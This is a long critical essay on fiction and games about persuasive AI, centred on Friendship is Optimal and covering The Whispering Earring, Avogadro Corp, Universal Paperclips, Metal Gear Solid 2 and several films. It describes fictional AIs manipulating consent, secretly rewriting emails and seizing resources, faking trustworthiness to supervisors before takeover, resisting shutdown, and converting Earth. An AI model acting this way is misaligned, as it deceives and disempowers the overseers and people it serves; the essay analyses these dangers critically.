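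Then he sees Butterscotch across the dining hall and finds her the most beautiful creature he has ever seen. He never felt that way about her when he was human. He wonders whether CelestAI left something out of its list of changes or doesn't count sexual preference as part of a person's character. He also worries about what would happen to Butterscotch if he turned her down, since she was made for him and now has a mind of her own. He reasons that a machine that can read his mind and is determined to satisfy him would never put him in a position that made him feel guilty, so he decides to trust it.

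Lars is harder to persuade. He hates the ponies, and in the fifth chapter he comes to Hanna's office only to find out where she has gone. CelestAI tells him that everyone will eventually choose to upload, but he doesn't believe it. He says it has so far persuaded only the dying, computer nerds, pony fans, a man who had already arranged to have himself frozen after death, and Hanna. He has a fair point that these people aren't typical, and it makes him feel safe. He dares CelestAI to persuade him. It shows him a party with a huge barrel of beer and two pretty mares, and he thinks he would enjoy the party but would never become a pony for it, least of all for $15,000.

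That is the price for foreigners under a deal CelestAI has already made with the Japanese government, which will keep 40 per cent. CelestAI could have charged nothing, but it explains that a generous AI appearing from nowhere would remind people of Hollywood films in which AI exterminates humanity. A high price and the approval of a rich country make the service look respectable. Lars asks how many customers to expect at that price, and CelestAI invites him to work it out himself. He guesses that half a million cancer patients a year might accept. When the Japanese deal lapses, Hofvarpnir will make about $4,000 on each, or two billion dollars a year, and Lars stops objecting.

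Steven_Bukal, a LessWrong reader who commented on the draft, thought new readers might wonder why Lars never tries to shut the machine down. He assumed that CelestAI would have made itself unbeatable before doing anything to annoy people. He also liked how the story shows that whoever talks to a superintelligence probably leaves in the state of mind it wanted. On that reading, CelestAI got what it wanted at the party, even if its sales pitch seemed to fail. Lars left convinced that ordinary people were safe, so he saw no reason to interfere. CelestAI had followed its truth rule and told him nothing false, but he didn't believe what it said.

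Lars allows the business for the money, but he agrees to upload only once he is drunk and the things his money could buy have declined. As more people leave, he complains that he is rich but has nothing worth spending his money on. CelestAI gets him to visit an Equestria Experience centre, where people can try the virtual world, and he becomes drunk on a single virtual beer. The story hints that CelestAI has injected alcohol into his blood. He then says yes to uploading, which is enough under the rule.

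His first month as a pony called Hoppy Times is wretched. He then learns that CelestAI could have altered his mind to make him enjoy it, but only with his consent, which he would have refused at the start. He asks why it didn't lead him to want the change. CelestAI stares at him until he realises that it has done so.

CelestAI tries to persuade the last man on Earth to upload, but he refuses until he dies. CelestAI lets him die rather than take him against his will, which shows that the rule has some force. But soon after his death, nobody protected by the rule remains on Earth, and CelestAI begins to take the planet apart.

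### How the world empties

It takes a few decades to get that far, and the main cause is the departures themselves, which push other people to leave. Some of those who upload had essential but unsatisfying jobs. If the nurses on a ward leave, their patients may have to go too, including some who had meant to stay. Each person who uploads makes a private choice that leaves the world a little worse for the neighbours, without asking them.

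CelestAI isn't allowed to coerce anyone, but it may arrange events to leave a person with no attractive alternative. Lars objects that this amounts to coercion, but CelestAI answers that it doesn't meet the definition in its program. In Afghanistan, suicide bombers try to destroy the centres and achieve nothing. Rachel, a girl abused by her mother, runs away to a centre and becomes a winged foal called Almond Tart. It is hard to wish her back home, even though it is doubtful that a frightened child can consent to the end of her human life.

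After the last man dies, CelestAI converts the Earth into computing material to run Equestria, killing every other living thing. It does the same to the solar system and the Milky Way, then sends copies of itself to other galaxies. Hanna had not thought to limit how much matter it could use, and her consent rule protects only beings who meet the program's definition of a human. CelestAI finds one six-limbed alien species whose brains are similar enough to qualify, and persuades them to upload. It destroys other intelligent species for their matter. The uploaded ponies continue to live happily and will probably never learn about this destruction.

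### Why the consent rule fails

In this invented example, a machine must get each of 1,000 people to agree to be uploaded. It has three scripts to choose from.

| Script | People who say yes | Share of them who understand | Informed yeses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plain account: the scan destroys your brain, a copy lives on as a pony, and no one can undo it | 200 | 90% | 180 |
| A brochure with green meadows on the front and the scan in small print on the back | 550 | 50% | 275 |
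| A strong drink late at night, then a call from an uploaded sister who misses you | 850 | 10% | 85 |

If the rule requires only the word "yes", the machine compares 200, 550 and 850 and picks the script with the drink and the sister. It need not be trying to confuse people, because their understanding doesn't affect its choice. Let *p*(*s*) be the probability that script *s* gets a yes, and *u*(*s*) the share of those who say yes who understand what they agreed to. The machine picks the script with the highest *p*(*s*), however low *u*(*s*) is.

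Telling the machine to maximise informed yeses, *p* × *u*, would make it choose the brochure, which still uploads 275 people who don't know what they have agreed to. Making it choose the plain account would take something like a ban on every script that leaves fewer than 80 per cent understanding the offer. A cleverer machine makes the problem worse because it can search more scripts. The honest script might happen to sell best out of three, but the best seller out of millions will probably mislead people somehow, unless understanding the offer makes them keener on it.

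Under the rule, a yes is also final, while a no lasts only until the machine asks again. Suppose, in another invented example, that a woman has a 5 per cent chance of agreeing each month, whatever happened the month before. The chance that she is still refusing after five years is 0.95 to the power of 60, or just under 5 per cent, so she has almost certainly become a pony by then, even though she was unlikely to agree in any given month.

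Medicine has long had stricter standards for consent. A patient agreeing to an operation is supposed to be fit to decide, know what the surgeon will do, and not be under pressure. Lars was drunk when he consented, and David agreed to a phrase without knowing what it covered. As the last towns emptied, anyone still living in one was under pressure, even if nobody had threatened them.

Hanna could have written some of this into her rules, such as by requiring CelestAI to wait until people were sober, give them a month to change their minds and pay for an independent adviser. Those rules would have prevented the scene with the beer, and perhaps David's trip to Osaka. They would have been less help to a woman in a town with no doctor or shops, because she might sensibly say yes even after CelestAI read her the plain account.

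When Lars questions CelestAI's remark that it "decided" certain programmers should be uploaded, it explains that it decides people will be uploaded and then they agree. Consent works as a safeguard between people because the person asking can't settle the answer beforehand. A surgeon whose patient says no can argue a little, but he can't close her workplace, invent a friend for her and ask again every month for the rest of her life. Hanna's rule required CelestAI to get a person's consent before uploading them, but it left CelestAI in control of almost everything that led up to their answer.

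### Would you plug in?

However, the people who say yes end up satisfied, and some readers think this matters more than how CelestAI got them to agree. According to TV Tropes' *YMMV / Friendship is Optimal*, a companion page on how audiences reacted, some readers had to be told that the story was cosmic horror and not wish-fulfilment. Iceman's intention doesn't settle whether the ending is a catastrophe, though, because a writer can set out to describe one and describe something better by mistake.

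Readers who call the ending a horror can draw on the philosopher Robert Nozick, who imagined a machine that could give people any experience they liked in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). You would float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain, believing that you were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick expected most people to refuse, and concluded that we care about more than how our lives feel from the inside. He argued that we want to do things, not merely feel as if we had done them. We also want to be a certain kind of person, and someone floating in a tank is neither brave nor kind. Finally, the machine would limit us to a man-made world, with nothing deeper in it than what people put there.

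Equestria is a better place than Nozick's tank. Light Sparks has to learn magic from the beginning, and on his first evening he lifts a small book about an inch before dropping it. Butterscotch has her own mind, so she benefits when he is kind to her. These two facts answer much of Nozick's worry about doing and being. The last worry remains, because CelestAI tells Light Sparks that it designed his world so every step he takes eventually leads to some satisfaction. Nozick's tank also opens every two years, whereas an uploaded person has no body to return to.

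Experiments have since made Nozick's verdict look less secure. In a 2010 paper, *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?*, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the question. He asked students to imagine learning that they were already in the machine and that their whole life so far had been a simulation, then asked whether they would leave. They split roughly evenly when he told them nothing about the life waiting outside, and also when he told them that in reality they were rich artists living in Monaco. When the real life was in a high-security prison, 87 per cent chose to stay.

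If people cared about reality above all, far more of them would have chosen to leave for Monaco. De Brigard concluded that many of those who refuse Nozick's offer are attached to the life they have, whether or not it is real. In 2014, another philosopher, Dan Weijers, found that most people refused the machine in its usual form. When he asked them instead to choose on behalf of a stranger who had already spent half his life in one, slightly more than half chose the machine. Both experiments rely on answers to an imaginary question with nothing at stake, and people might well behave differently if they were offered a real machine.

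These results support readers who like the ending, because they weaken the evidence that people want reality for its own sake. But they would also be useful to CelestAI, since they suggest that people will move into a machine if it already feels like home or if the world outside has become bad enough. David had spent a long time in Equestria before he moved there. Lars and the people who left after him were choosing between Equestria and a world that was falling apart, which is closer to De Brigard's prison scenario than to his Monaco one.

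### Can satisfied people be wrong?

The ponies' satisfaction is poor evidence that they have been given something good, because CelestAI has influenced what they want. Nearly all of them would say that they are glad they came, and most don't get bored in the hundreds of millions of years that the story follows them. The political theorist Jon Elster discussed a human version of this problem in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. People may likewise come to want only what they can get, and then be satisfied with it whether or not it is good.

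CelestAI shapes its ponies in several ways, some of which it explains to Light Sparks over dinner. It made all 132 ponies around him, few enough for one person to keep up relationships with them all. They are all friendly, and CelestAI expects that a former human who can win acceptance only by being friendly will become so. Ponies also earn coins called bits for pleasing one another. Light Sparks objects that paying people to be kind makes them kind for the money. CelestAI knows the research on this, so it usually lets ponies find their bits later, without learning what they were for. It also changes brains directly, as it did when Lars asked. Lars now likes being a pony, but we can learn as little from that as from Forester's enthusiasm for the humanoids.

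A defender of CelestAI can reply that something shapes everybody's wants. A child who learns the violin comes to love music she would once have found dull, and no one concludes that her love is worthless. CelestAI also needs people's permission to rewrite them, unlike the humanoids, who operated on anyone who was unhappy. Until it gets that permission, it has to satisfy people as they are.

The reply works better for David than for Lars. David wanted love and company before he met CelestAI, and he got both. If CelestAI did rewire his attraction to Butterscotch, it did so to give him something he already wanted. Lars wanted money, beer and women, and he did not want to be a pony. CelestAI made him miserable until he asked it to remove that objection. The violin teacher may also change what her pupil wants, but the pupil can give up, find another teacher or decide as an adult that the lessons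 were a waste of time. Hardly any outcome in Equestria would count against CelestAI, because it works to remove any dissatisfaction a pony feels.

The ponies' happiness may still be real, but it doesn't show that CelestAI was right, so anyone who approves of the ending needs another argument.

### Lucky, compared with what?

The best such argument compares Equestria with the likely alternatives. *Friendship is Optimal*, a post on the discussion forum for a science fiction setting called the Eldraeverse, makes it briefly. Most humans in the story survive as minds recognisably descended from their earlier selves, and they even have their values satisfied. The post argues that they got "absurdly" lucky by the standards of everyone who tinkers with building godlike machines, especially as other people in the story were trying to build them too.

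Iceman's plot supports this. Without CelestAI, the programmer in Seattle would have spread his smiling virus over nearly all the world, and CelestAI says that people invent something like it almost every day. Hanna also seems to have roughly foreseen what her machine would do and preferred it to what a worse AI would have done. And people had been dying all along. If uploading works, it ended death by cancer and gave Rachel somewhere to go. A reader who calls the outcome a disaster should say which available future would have been better.

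That last challenge is harder to answer inside the story than outside it, because Iceman chose the alternatives and made all of them terrible. Nobody in the story builds an AI that cures cancer and leaves the planet alone, but that isn't evidence about the real world. The Eldraeverse post also qualifies its case for good luck with an "And yet", saying that its own setting's godlike machine would also happily satisfy people through ponies, with "rather tighter consent rules" and ethical constraints.

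Whether CelestAI ends humanity also depends on whether people survive being uploaded. The pony who wakes up may be David, or David may have died in Osaka and been replaced by a copy with his memories. If he died, everyone in the story who agreed to upload agreed to be killed. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit considered a similar machine, which destroys a traveller's body and builds an exact replica on Mars. He argued that what matters is whether the traveller's memories and character continue, and that we worry too much about whether the replica is the same person. On his view, most of humanity survived in the way that matters, though somewhat altered. Readers who disagree with him will think that CelestAI killed several billion people, even though they consented.

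Even readers who accept Parfit's view have to consider what happened to the other species. CelestAI destroyed whole civilisations to give the ponies more computing power, and those civilisations had not consented and got nothing in return. If they matter at all, the ending is not good, however happy the ponies are. The only defence seems to be that a worse machine would have killed those civilisations too.

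Humanity itself has lost control of its future, although the ponies are not in pain and have most of what they wanted as human beings. They have no means of stopping CelestAI. If they learned about the six-limbed species or the ones that didn't qualify, they would have no vote, no way to shut CelestAI down and no planet to return to. They would also find it hard to organise, because most emigrants live in separate worlds among ponies that CelestAI made for them. This loss of control without unhappiness fits Bostrom's "false utopia" quite closely.

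### The sequels

Iceman let other writers use the setting and created a group for their stories, which readers call the Optimalverse. Writers have contributed many stories, and several take up what the original leaves out or covers only briefly.

Defoloce's "Always Say No" takes place after most people have gone. According to TV Tropes' *Friendship Is Optimal* page for that sequel, CelestAI enlists Greg, a former American soldier, to help it reach people who are now ready to upload. The original gives much less space to the collapse of civilisation than to the pleasures of Equestria, while Greg's story makes the reader look at what those pleasures did to everyone else. Following the title's advice is the only defence that could have worked against CelestAI, because a person has to agree only once to be uploaded.

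Another sequel starts before anyone knows what CelestAI is. In Skyros's *Friendship is Optimal: Veritas Vos Liberabit* (2015), a man called Ryan Szilard suspects that Hofvarpnir is building a general AI, and gets drawn into a conflict that shows him things about himself he would rather have ignored. The Latin means "the truth will set you free", which is doubtful in this world, since CelestAI told Lars the truth and he did nothing. The twelfth chapter opens with a passage from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, who thought that people can't decide what to do until they know which story they are part of. Light Sparks knows which story he is part of, but he went on eating his dinner when CelestAI told him that it was writing that story for him.

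## What other ways of persuading people have writers and game designers given the machine?

CelestAI could offer people a whole world and hundreds of millions of years to enjoy it. The machines in other stories and games offer less, such as a tip about breakfast or a better-worded email. Most of them also ask for much less in return, but several still end up in control.

### Advice that is always right

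In October 2012 the blogger Scott Alexander posted a very short story, "The Whispering Earring", under the heading *Clarity didn't work, trying mysterianism*. In the story, a magical topaz earring stands in for the machine. It gives its wearer advice that always starts "Better for you if you..." and is never wrong. The advice aims only at the wearer's happiness, so if someone would be happiest doing a poor day's work and going home to bed, the earring recommends that.

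The earring's first suggestion is "Better for you if you take me off", and it never repeats this to a wearer who ignores it. After that it advises on major decisions, such as whether to become a soldier. As it gets to know the wearer, it moves on to bedtimes and breakfasts. In the end it speaks in hisses and clicks that each correspond to a muscle movement, and the wearer's body learns to follow them by reflex. Wearers usually end up rich and much loved, with large, happy families. But the priests who prepare their bodies for burial find that the neocortex, the part of the brain that does most of our reasoning, has wasted away. An investigator, Kadmi Rachumion, puts the earring on, questions it for two hours, takes it off and advises the city to lock it away for good.

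A wearer compares the earring's idea for breakfast with their own, and the earring's is better. The same thing happens at every later decision. The earring advises them about whether to wear it only at the start, when they have no reason yet to believe it, and has stopped mentioning the subject by the time they know it is always right.

According to the city's records of 274 wearers, everyone who disobeyed the earring's advice regretted it, and no one regretted following it. Yet everyone who kept the earring on had already disobeyed its advice to take it off. Taken literally, the records mean that they must all have regretted wearing it, which is hard to reconcile with their contented lives. Perhaps too little of them remained by the end to feel regret.

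One commenter on the post didn't see the problem, since somebody would still be living a successful life. Alexander asked whether she would swallow a parasitic worm that ate her brain, absorbed her goals and lived much the same life, only better. Another commenter noticed that the earring's advice is better than the wearer's own judgement but not always the best possible, so a person whose judgement would have improved with practice might lose by listening. A third thought the shrunken brains made the danger too easy to spot, and imagined glasses that changed how things looked and tasted according to their consequences. Salad would taste amazing and a swindler would look like one. The wearer could set the strength with a knob, and would never feel that anyone else was in charge.

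Most people read the story as a warning against handing decisions to a kindly optimizer, and some now apply it to AI assistants. *Contra The Usual Interpretation Of The Whispering Earring* disagrees, arguing that anything that can reproduce a person's memories, goals and values must contain a very faithful model of them, and that such a model is that person in most of the ways that matter. This is close to Parfit's view of the replica on Mars. But the argument depends on the earring modelling the whole person, and an earring that only predicted what would please them might give the same advice.

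*The Whispering Earring (Scott Alexander)*, a forum discussion, quotes Alexander's later explanation that the parable was about the danger of becoming too powerful yourself, not about technology. A commenter replied that the two can hardly be separated, because technology is how ordinary people get that much power.

### Advice with a coupon

In Ken Liu's *The Perfect Match* (*Lightspeed*, 2012), a California paralegal named Sai runs his life with the help of Tilly, an AI assistant owned by Centillion, a company that began as a search engine. Tilly wakes him at the best point in his sleep cycle. When he wants coffee, it talks him into a smoothie instead and gives him a coupon. It finds him a date called Ellen and predicts that he will be in love for at least six months.

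Tilly's suggestions usually cost money. When Sai says he doesn't want to spend any more, Tilly replies that his savings rate is on target and that it has calculated how much he should consume each day so he won't regret wasting his youth. Its objective seems to combine his satisfaction with Centillion's income. He can't easily separate the two, because he generally likes what he buys.

The date goes so smoothly that it is slightly dull. During a pause, Tilly suggests Japanese desserts in Sai's earpiece, and he finds that he wants something sweet. He can't tell whether Tilly noticed the craving or caused it. He switches Tilly off. Ellen is shocked. She listens to her own earpiece and decides to go home.

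Sai's neighbour Jenny, who grew up with state surveillance in China, shows him a decaying part of the city. Some people preferred to live among their own race, so Centillion ranked property listings to suit them. It removed no listings, but the effect of the rankings grew until the city was segregated. Most people don't know this, because they also get their news through Centillion. Jenny and her friends plan to corrupt the company's user profiles with a virus, and Sai smuggles it into a Centillion lawyer's laptop inside a charging cable.

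The company has known about the plot since Sai's first visit to Jenny's flat, when his phone picked up the vibrations of her typing. Its founder, Christian Rinn, gives them tea and offers them jobs. He tells Sai that Jenny moved in next door in order to use him. He says that no search engine can be neutral, because it has to put something first. He asks Sai for his mother's phone number, which Sai doesn't know without Tilly. He argues that whoever replaced Centillion would probably be worse, and says that if they refuse and go public, nobody will ever find what they write.

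Rinn is right that every ranking involves a choice, but that doesn't justify one company making nearly all the choices in secret. Sai's dependence is real too, although Centillion spent years creating it. Rinn's final point is a threat, which he wouldn't need if his other arguments were enough. He also makes the threat himself, so the story is partly about people using a machine as a tool. When Lightspeed's *Author Spotlight* asked Liu whether such algorithms were something to embrace or worry about, he began by saying that it depended on one's perspective.

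That night Sai is at home with Tilly again. It offers him hot cider, which sounds perfect, but he says no. He asks it to wake him with Frank Sinatra's "My Way," then asks it to turn itself off, but a red light keeps blinking in the dark.

### Well-written messages

While Tilly persuades the person it serves, the machine in William Hertling's novel *Avogadro Corp* (2011) persuades everybody its user writes to. David Ryan, an engineer at an internet company much like Google, designs ELOPe, a program that improves emails by rewriting the sender's draft based on what has won the recipient over in the past. When the company threatens to cancel the project, David secretly instructs the program to promote the project's success.

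ELOPe now has an objective of its own and a way to pursue it. It starts altering and sending messages without being asked, and obtains servers, money and staff this way. David's team is delighted at first. People agree because each request is reasonable, comes from a colleague and is worded the way they like. By the time its makers understand what is happening, the program has obtained armed protection for some of its data centres, and their attempt to destroy it fails.

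Better wording could matter a great deal when several people must all agree. To take an invented example, suppose a project needs approval from five managers, and each has a 30 per cent chance of saying yes to an ordinary email. The chance that all five agree is 0.3 to the power of 5, or about 0.24 per cent. If ELOPe's rewording doubles each manager's chance to 60 per cent, the chance that all five agree rises to nearly 8 per cent, which is 32 times as high. No manager need notice anything odd, because a 60 per cent chance of agreeing is ordinary.

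ELOPe's scheme has a weakness that CelestAI's did not. It fails if two managers talk in person and discover that one of them never wrote an email the other received. It therefore needs people who rely on email and seldom check with each other, which is perhaps easier to believe of a large company than of a whole country. Readers don't seem to have minded. Singularity Weblog reports that the novel won a science fiction book of the year award, and that people have called Hertling's books "frighteningly plausible".

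### Earned trust

Frank Lantz's browser game *Universal Paperclips* (2017) casts the player as Bostrom's paperclip machine. The game opens with a button that makes one paperclip. The player sells the clips, adjusts the price, buys wire and advertising, and soon has machines that make clips automatically.

The AI also needs computing power, and its human supervisors allow it more processors and memory only as they come to trust it. The game measures trust as a number that starts at 2. It rises by one when the player has made 3,000 clips, then again at 5,000, 8,000 and 13,000, and each new threshold is the sum of the previous two. A player who earned trust only by making clips would need roughly 570 sextillion of them (57 followed by 22 zeros) to reach 100.

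There are quicker ways. The AI can write a limerick or solve an old problem in geometry for a point each. It can also give cash to the supervisors, which the game calls a token of goodwill. The largest rewards come later, for services to humanity:

| Project | Trust gained |
|---|---|
| A cure for cancer | 10 |
| World peace | 12 |
| An end to global warming | 15 |
| A cure for male baldness | 20 |

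Meanwhile the marketing improves. The player unlocks a slogan, then a catchy jingle, then a technique that uses sound to influence shoppers' brains, which uses up a point of trust. The last step is a fleet of HypnoDrones, which the game describes as flying brand ambassadors. Releasing them takes 100 trust. Once they are out, the money, customers and trust vanish from the screen, and the AI can use everything on Earth to make paperclips. The player converts the planet and eventually the rest of the universe.

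The four cures supply 57 of the 100 points, and they work: cancer patients in this world do get better. The supervisors judge the AI by its results, which is how people usually decide whom to trust. But a machine that cared only about paperclips would have cured the same patients as one that cared about them, so the supervisors can't tell which kind they have until the drones are in the air.

Underhill's story makes the reader feel what living with the humanoids is like. Lantz's game puts the player in the machine's position, where human beings appear only as a percentage labelled "public demand" and a trust score. The player spends resources to bring about world peace and gets a reward for it, but curing baldness earns a bigger one. Players release the drones without disliking anybody, because it is the next thing to do and they want to see the number go up. That makes it easier to understand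 how a machine could be so useful to people while caring nothing for them.

Universal Paperclips is weaker evidence of how a real AI would behave. Players know that the victims are imaginary, and Lantz gives them no way to continue the game while leaving people in charge. Unlike a machine built to make paperclips, players can also get bored and stop.

### Control of information

In *Metal Gear Solid 2: Sons of Liberty* (2001), directed by Hideo Kojima for Konami, the player obeys a machine without knowing it. The player controls Raiden, a young soldier sent to free hostages from terrorists at an offshore plant. A commander he calls the Colonel gives him orders by radio, and his girlfriend Rose encourages him. Late in the game, a computer virus makes the Colonel talk nonsense, and Raiden learns that he has been obeying an AI. He thinks it has been destroyed, but it calls him again on the roof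 of Federal Hall in New York. It speaks for the Patriots, the secret rulers of the United States, and explains at length what they want.

1. Evolution keeps some genes and discards others. Human culture used to work in a similar way, because most of what people said and wrote disappeared.
2. Computers now preserve everything, including rumours, slander and trivia.
3. People withdraw into small groups, each with a convenient truth of its own. These truths never meet, so nobody is ever proved wrong.
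4. Society will therefore stagnate unless somebody selects what is worth keeping, and only the AI is able to read it all.

Raiden takes this for censorship. The AI replies that its plan is "not to control content, but to create context". When he insists that he will decide for himself what to believe, it asks whether that idea is his own or something he heard from Solid Snake, the veteran soldier he admires. It tells him that the whole mission was an experiment. The Patriots staged events resembling one of Snake's old missions to see whether the right circumstances could steer a person's behaviour, and Raiden did what they expected.

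The second and third steps remain convincing, even though the script predates Facebook and Twitter. The fourth doesn't follow from them. If nobody can read everything, that is a reason for many people to share the sorting. The AI has shown only that it can fool one tired soldier. It may be right that Raiden got his opinions from somebody else, but most people do, and that doesn't give a stranger the right to choose them.

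The AI fails to win Raiden over. It wants him to kill Solidus, a former president who has rebelled against the Patriots, but Raiden no longer wants to do anything for it. The AI reminds him that if he dies, a dead comrade's child will die too, so he has to fight and win. He kills Solidus, as the plan required. Afterwards he throws away a set of dog tags bearing the name the player typed in earlier, and Snake tells him to find something to believe in and pass it on. In the last scene, Snake and a friend discover that the Patriots' twelve leaders have been dead for about a century.

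Most citizens in the game never agree to any of this, because they don't know the Patriots exist. In that respect the game is closer to *The Matrix* than to "With Folded Hands". The player comes closest to consenting, having followed the Colonel's instructions for many hours because a voice on the radio gave them.

### Engineered quarrels

The program in Alexander's "Sort by Controversial" (2018) makes people confront each other's beliefs all the time, whereas the Patriots' AI worries about people who never do. In the story, a small technology company trains a network on 1.7 billion Reddit comments to predict which posts will be controversial. Shiri, the programmer in charge, then gets it to write controversial statements of its own.

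Reddit's published code shows the score such a network would learn to maximize. The score is the total number of votes raised to the power of the smaller side's votes divided by the larger side's, so it rises with both the number of votes and how evenly they split.

| Votes for | Votes against | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 100 | 1,000 to the power of 1/9 | about 2 |
| 600 | 400 | 1,000 to the power of 2/3 | 100 |
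| 500 | 500 | 1,000 to the power of 1 | 1,000 |

A statement scores highest when many people care about it and are evenly split over it. The formula doesn't measure whether the statement is true or whether arguing about it helps anyone.

Shiri and the narrator try the program on themselves by asking about their own work, and it proposes a design for their software. The narrator thinks the proposal is so obviously terrible that Shiri must have misunderstood the English, while she thinks it is more or less what they are already doing. They consult two senior colleagues, who immediately take opposite sides. Boing Boing reproduces the scene in which the four programmers, who were on good terms a few minutes earlier, go to their boss in a fury. The dispute ends in dismissal and comes close to violence. Later the narrator recognises some of the program's other statements in real American controversies,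 such as the one over the footballer Colin Kaepernick kneeling during the national anthem. He suspects someone is releasing them on purpose and retreats to the woods with a gun.

Each of these people already holds the opinion and is amazed to find that a colleague doesn't. Afterwards they can't forget what the others think. The program offers them nothing and doesn't try to change their minds. The term "scissor statement" comes from this story, and LessWrong's *scissors statements* defines it as a sentence selected to cause incendiary disagreements.

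In the MetaFilter discussion *Sort By Controversial* (2019), several readers objected that people have reasons for disagreeing, and that the Kaepernick argument was about racism, a dispute that began long before anybody knelt. On this view, the story mistakes what triggers a dispute for its underlying cause. Another reader noted that a network trained on old controversies would naturally produce similar ones, so the narrator doesn't need a conspiracy to explain what he sees. Someone else defended a weaker claim, that some ways of framing an issue turn it into a contest between kinds of people, and that websites profit from spreading them. This seems the best case for the story, because it doesn't require a sentence with magical powers. Boing Boing similarly read the story as a metaphor for politics on sites designed to maximise engagement.

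A LessWrong user later asked ChatGPT, in the GPT-4 era, to write real scissor statements. Readers of *real life sort by controversial* found them weak. They were familiar controversies in obnoxious language, whereas Alexander's statements look harmless until you discuss them with somebody.

### A machine that wants cat pictures

Naomi Kritzer's "Cat Pictures Please" (2015), which won a Hugo Award, has a much friendlier machine. A search engine becomes conscious without its makers noticing. It knows where its users live, what they buy and what kind of pornography they like, and it decides to use all this to help them. It consults several religious codes for guidance but finds that they don't fit its situation well. All it wants in return is pictures of cats. Steffen's *Hugo Short Story Review* explains that an AI doesn't need to be conscious to find what people search for, but it might need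 to be to find what would help them.

The search engine begins by trying to help users who post good cat pictures, and it can influence only what they see. It shows job openings and advertisements for counselling to a depressed woman who hates her work, and her life improves. A married pastor who is secretly gay takes much longer to respond. Another user ignores every opportunity, which exasperates the machine because it knows, or believes it knows, what would be good for these people.

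Centillion uses the same method on Sai. Kritzer's machine is better for people partly because it has nothing to sell them and partly because it is less persuasive. A woman who sees an advertisement for a therapist can still decide not to call. The machine also wants each person to have a better life outside the search engine, so it succeeds when they need it less, whereas Tilly would treat their reduced use as a gap in their profile.

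Even so, none of the people it helps knows that it has read their messages and used them to choose which advertisements they see. By the standard of Akbulut and colleagues, this might not be manipulation, because an honest advertisement for a therapist leaves a person free to think it over. It would be manipulation under a definition based on hidden influence. A machine with the same powers and slightly worse judgement could push someone towards a life that is wrong for them, and that person would have nobody to complain to.

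### Which of them need to lie?

| Work | What the machine wants | What people can't undo | Does it depend on deception? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The Whispering Earring" | The wearer's happiness | A wasted brain | No |
| "The Perfect Match" | Satisfied, spending users | Reliance on Tilly for work and memory | Partly: the advice doesn't, but the company's power does |
| *Avogadro Corp* | The survival of its project | A program that can defend itself | Yes |
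| *Universal Paperclips* | More paperclips | The release of the HypnoDrones | Partly: the cures are real, but their purpose is hidden |
| *Metal Gear Solid 2* | Control over what people know and believe | A culture the Patriots have already filtered | Yes |
| "Sort by Controversial" | An even, angry split | Knowing what the other side thinks | No |
| "Cat Pictures Please" | To help people, and cat pictures | Very little | No lies, but it works in secret |

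A rule against false statements would stop ELOPe from writing in other people's names and an AI from posing as the Colonel. It would do less to stop the Patriots' larger plan, because a machine that chooses what a whole country reads could mislead its people using only true reports.

A stricter rule might require the machine to reveal what it was doing and why. The supervisors in *Universal Paperclips* would presumably stop giving the AI processors if it told them that it was curing cancer to get them. Centillion would have to explain its property listings. Kritzer's search engine could probably continue as before, since many people would accept its career advice even if they knew it wanted cat photographs in return.

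The earring would pass both tests, because it has no hidden purpose and starts by telling people not to wear it. Alexander's scissor statements would be almost as hard to stop, because a warning label doesn't help someone who is sure the statement is true. His narrator tells readers who think they could resist that they may not yet have seen the statement that works on them.

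## How have film and television shown the persuasive AI, and how were they received?

A written story can follow the wearer of the whispering earring from one good piece of advice to the next, but a film has to show something. The Royal Society gave this as one reason AI in stories so often has a body. Directors who want a persuasive machine have given it a soothing voice, a pretty face or a person to speak for it, and several have also included a bomb in the plot.

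### Threats first, love later

In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), which Joseph Sargent directed from a novel by D. F. Jones, the computer uses force before persuasion. The United States gives control of its nuclear missiles to Colossus, a computer sealed inside a mountain, because a machine won't panic or lose its temper. Its designer, Charles Forbin, has made sure nobody can get in to tamper with it, much as Sledge did with the humanoids' brain. Colossus soon detects a Soviet computer with the same job and demands a link to it. When the two governments cut the link, both machines launch missiles, and one missile destroys a Soviet oil complex before the governments can give in.

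Colossus's objective is to prevent war, and it concludes that it must rule. In a worldwide broadcast, it announces that it brings peace, which may be "the peace of plenty and content or the peace of unburied death". Technicians have secretly been trying to disarm the missiles, so partway through the speech it sets off two warheads in their silos. It then promises an end to famine and disease. When it tells Forbin that people will come to love it in time, he answers "Never," and the film ends.

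The offer is a reasonable one. Asimov's Machines gave people much the same things, and Susan Calvin approved. But nobody in Sargent's film can find out whether people would have accepted it freely, because refusing means death. Reviewers liked the film, and it was shortlisted for a 1971 Hugo Award, but voters chose to give no award in its category.

### Pampered passengers

Centuries before Andrew Stanton's *WALL-E* (2008) begins, a company called Buy n Large sold people a luxury cruise while robots cleaned up the Earth, which was buried in rubbish, most of it sold by the same company. The clean-up failed, and the company secretly ordered the ships' autopilots never to come home. On one ship the autopilot, AUTO, still follows that order, and the passengers have not objected because they have not wanted to leave. When a plant shows the captain that the Earth can support life again, he wants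 to go back, but AUTO shuts him in his cabin. He struggles to his feet and switches AUTO off, and the passengers go home to farm.

The company did the persuading, not AUTO. AUTO serves people and uses force only when somebody tries to escape, as happened to Underhill. The captain fares better than Underhill because he can reach the switch on his machine.

The film earned more than $500 million and won the Academy Award for best animated feature. Some critics thought its portrayal of humans as fat and helpless was cruel. Stanton said he modelled them on babies and on what long stays in space do to the body. ABC News' *AI might be watching you* (2026), a selection of AI films by two Associated Press critics, calls the film's imagined future "remarkably haunting" for a children's film.

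### Falling for the machine

In Spike Jonze's *Her* (2013), a man becomes attached to an AI that has no hostile plan. Theodore, who writes other people's personal letters for a living and is getting divorced, buys a talking operating system that calls itself Samantha. It sorts his emails, laughs at his jokes and wants to hear about his day, and he falls in love with it. It also picks out his best letters and sends them to a publisher without telling him. The publisher accepts them and Theodore is touched, though the same act would be sinister in another film.

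Theodore then learns that Samantha is talking to 8,316 other people and is in love with 641 of them. Soon afterwards, all the operating systems leave together for somewhere people can't follow. Theodore writes a kind letter to his former wife and sits on the roof of his building with a friend.

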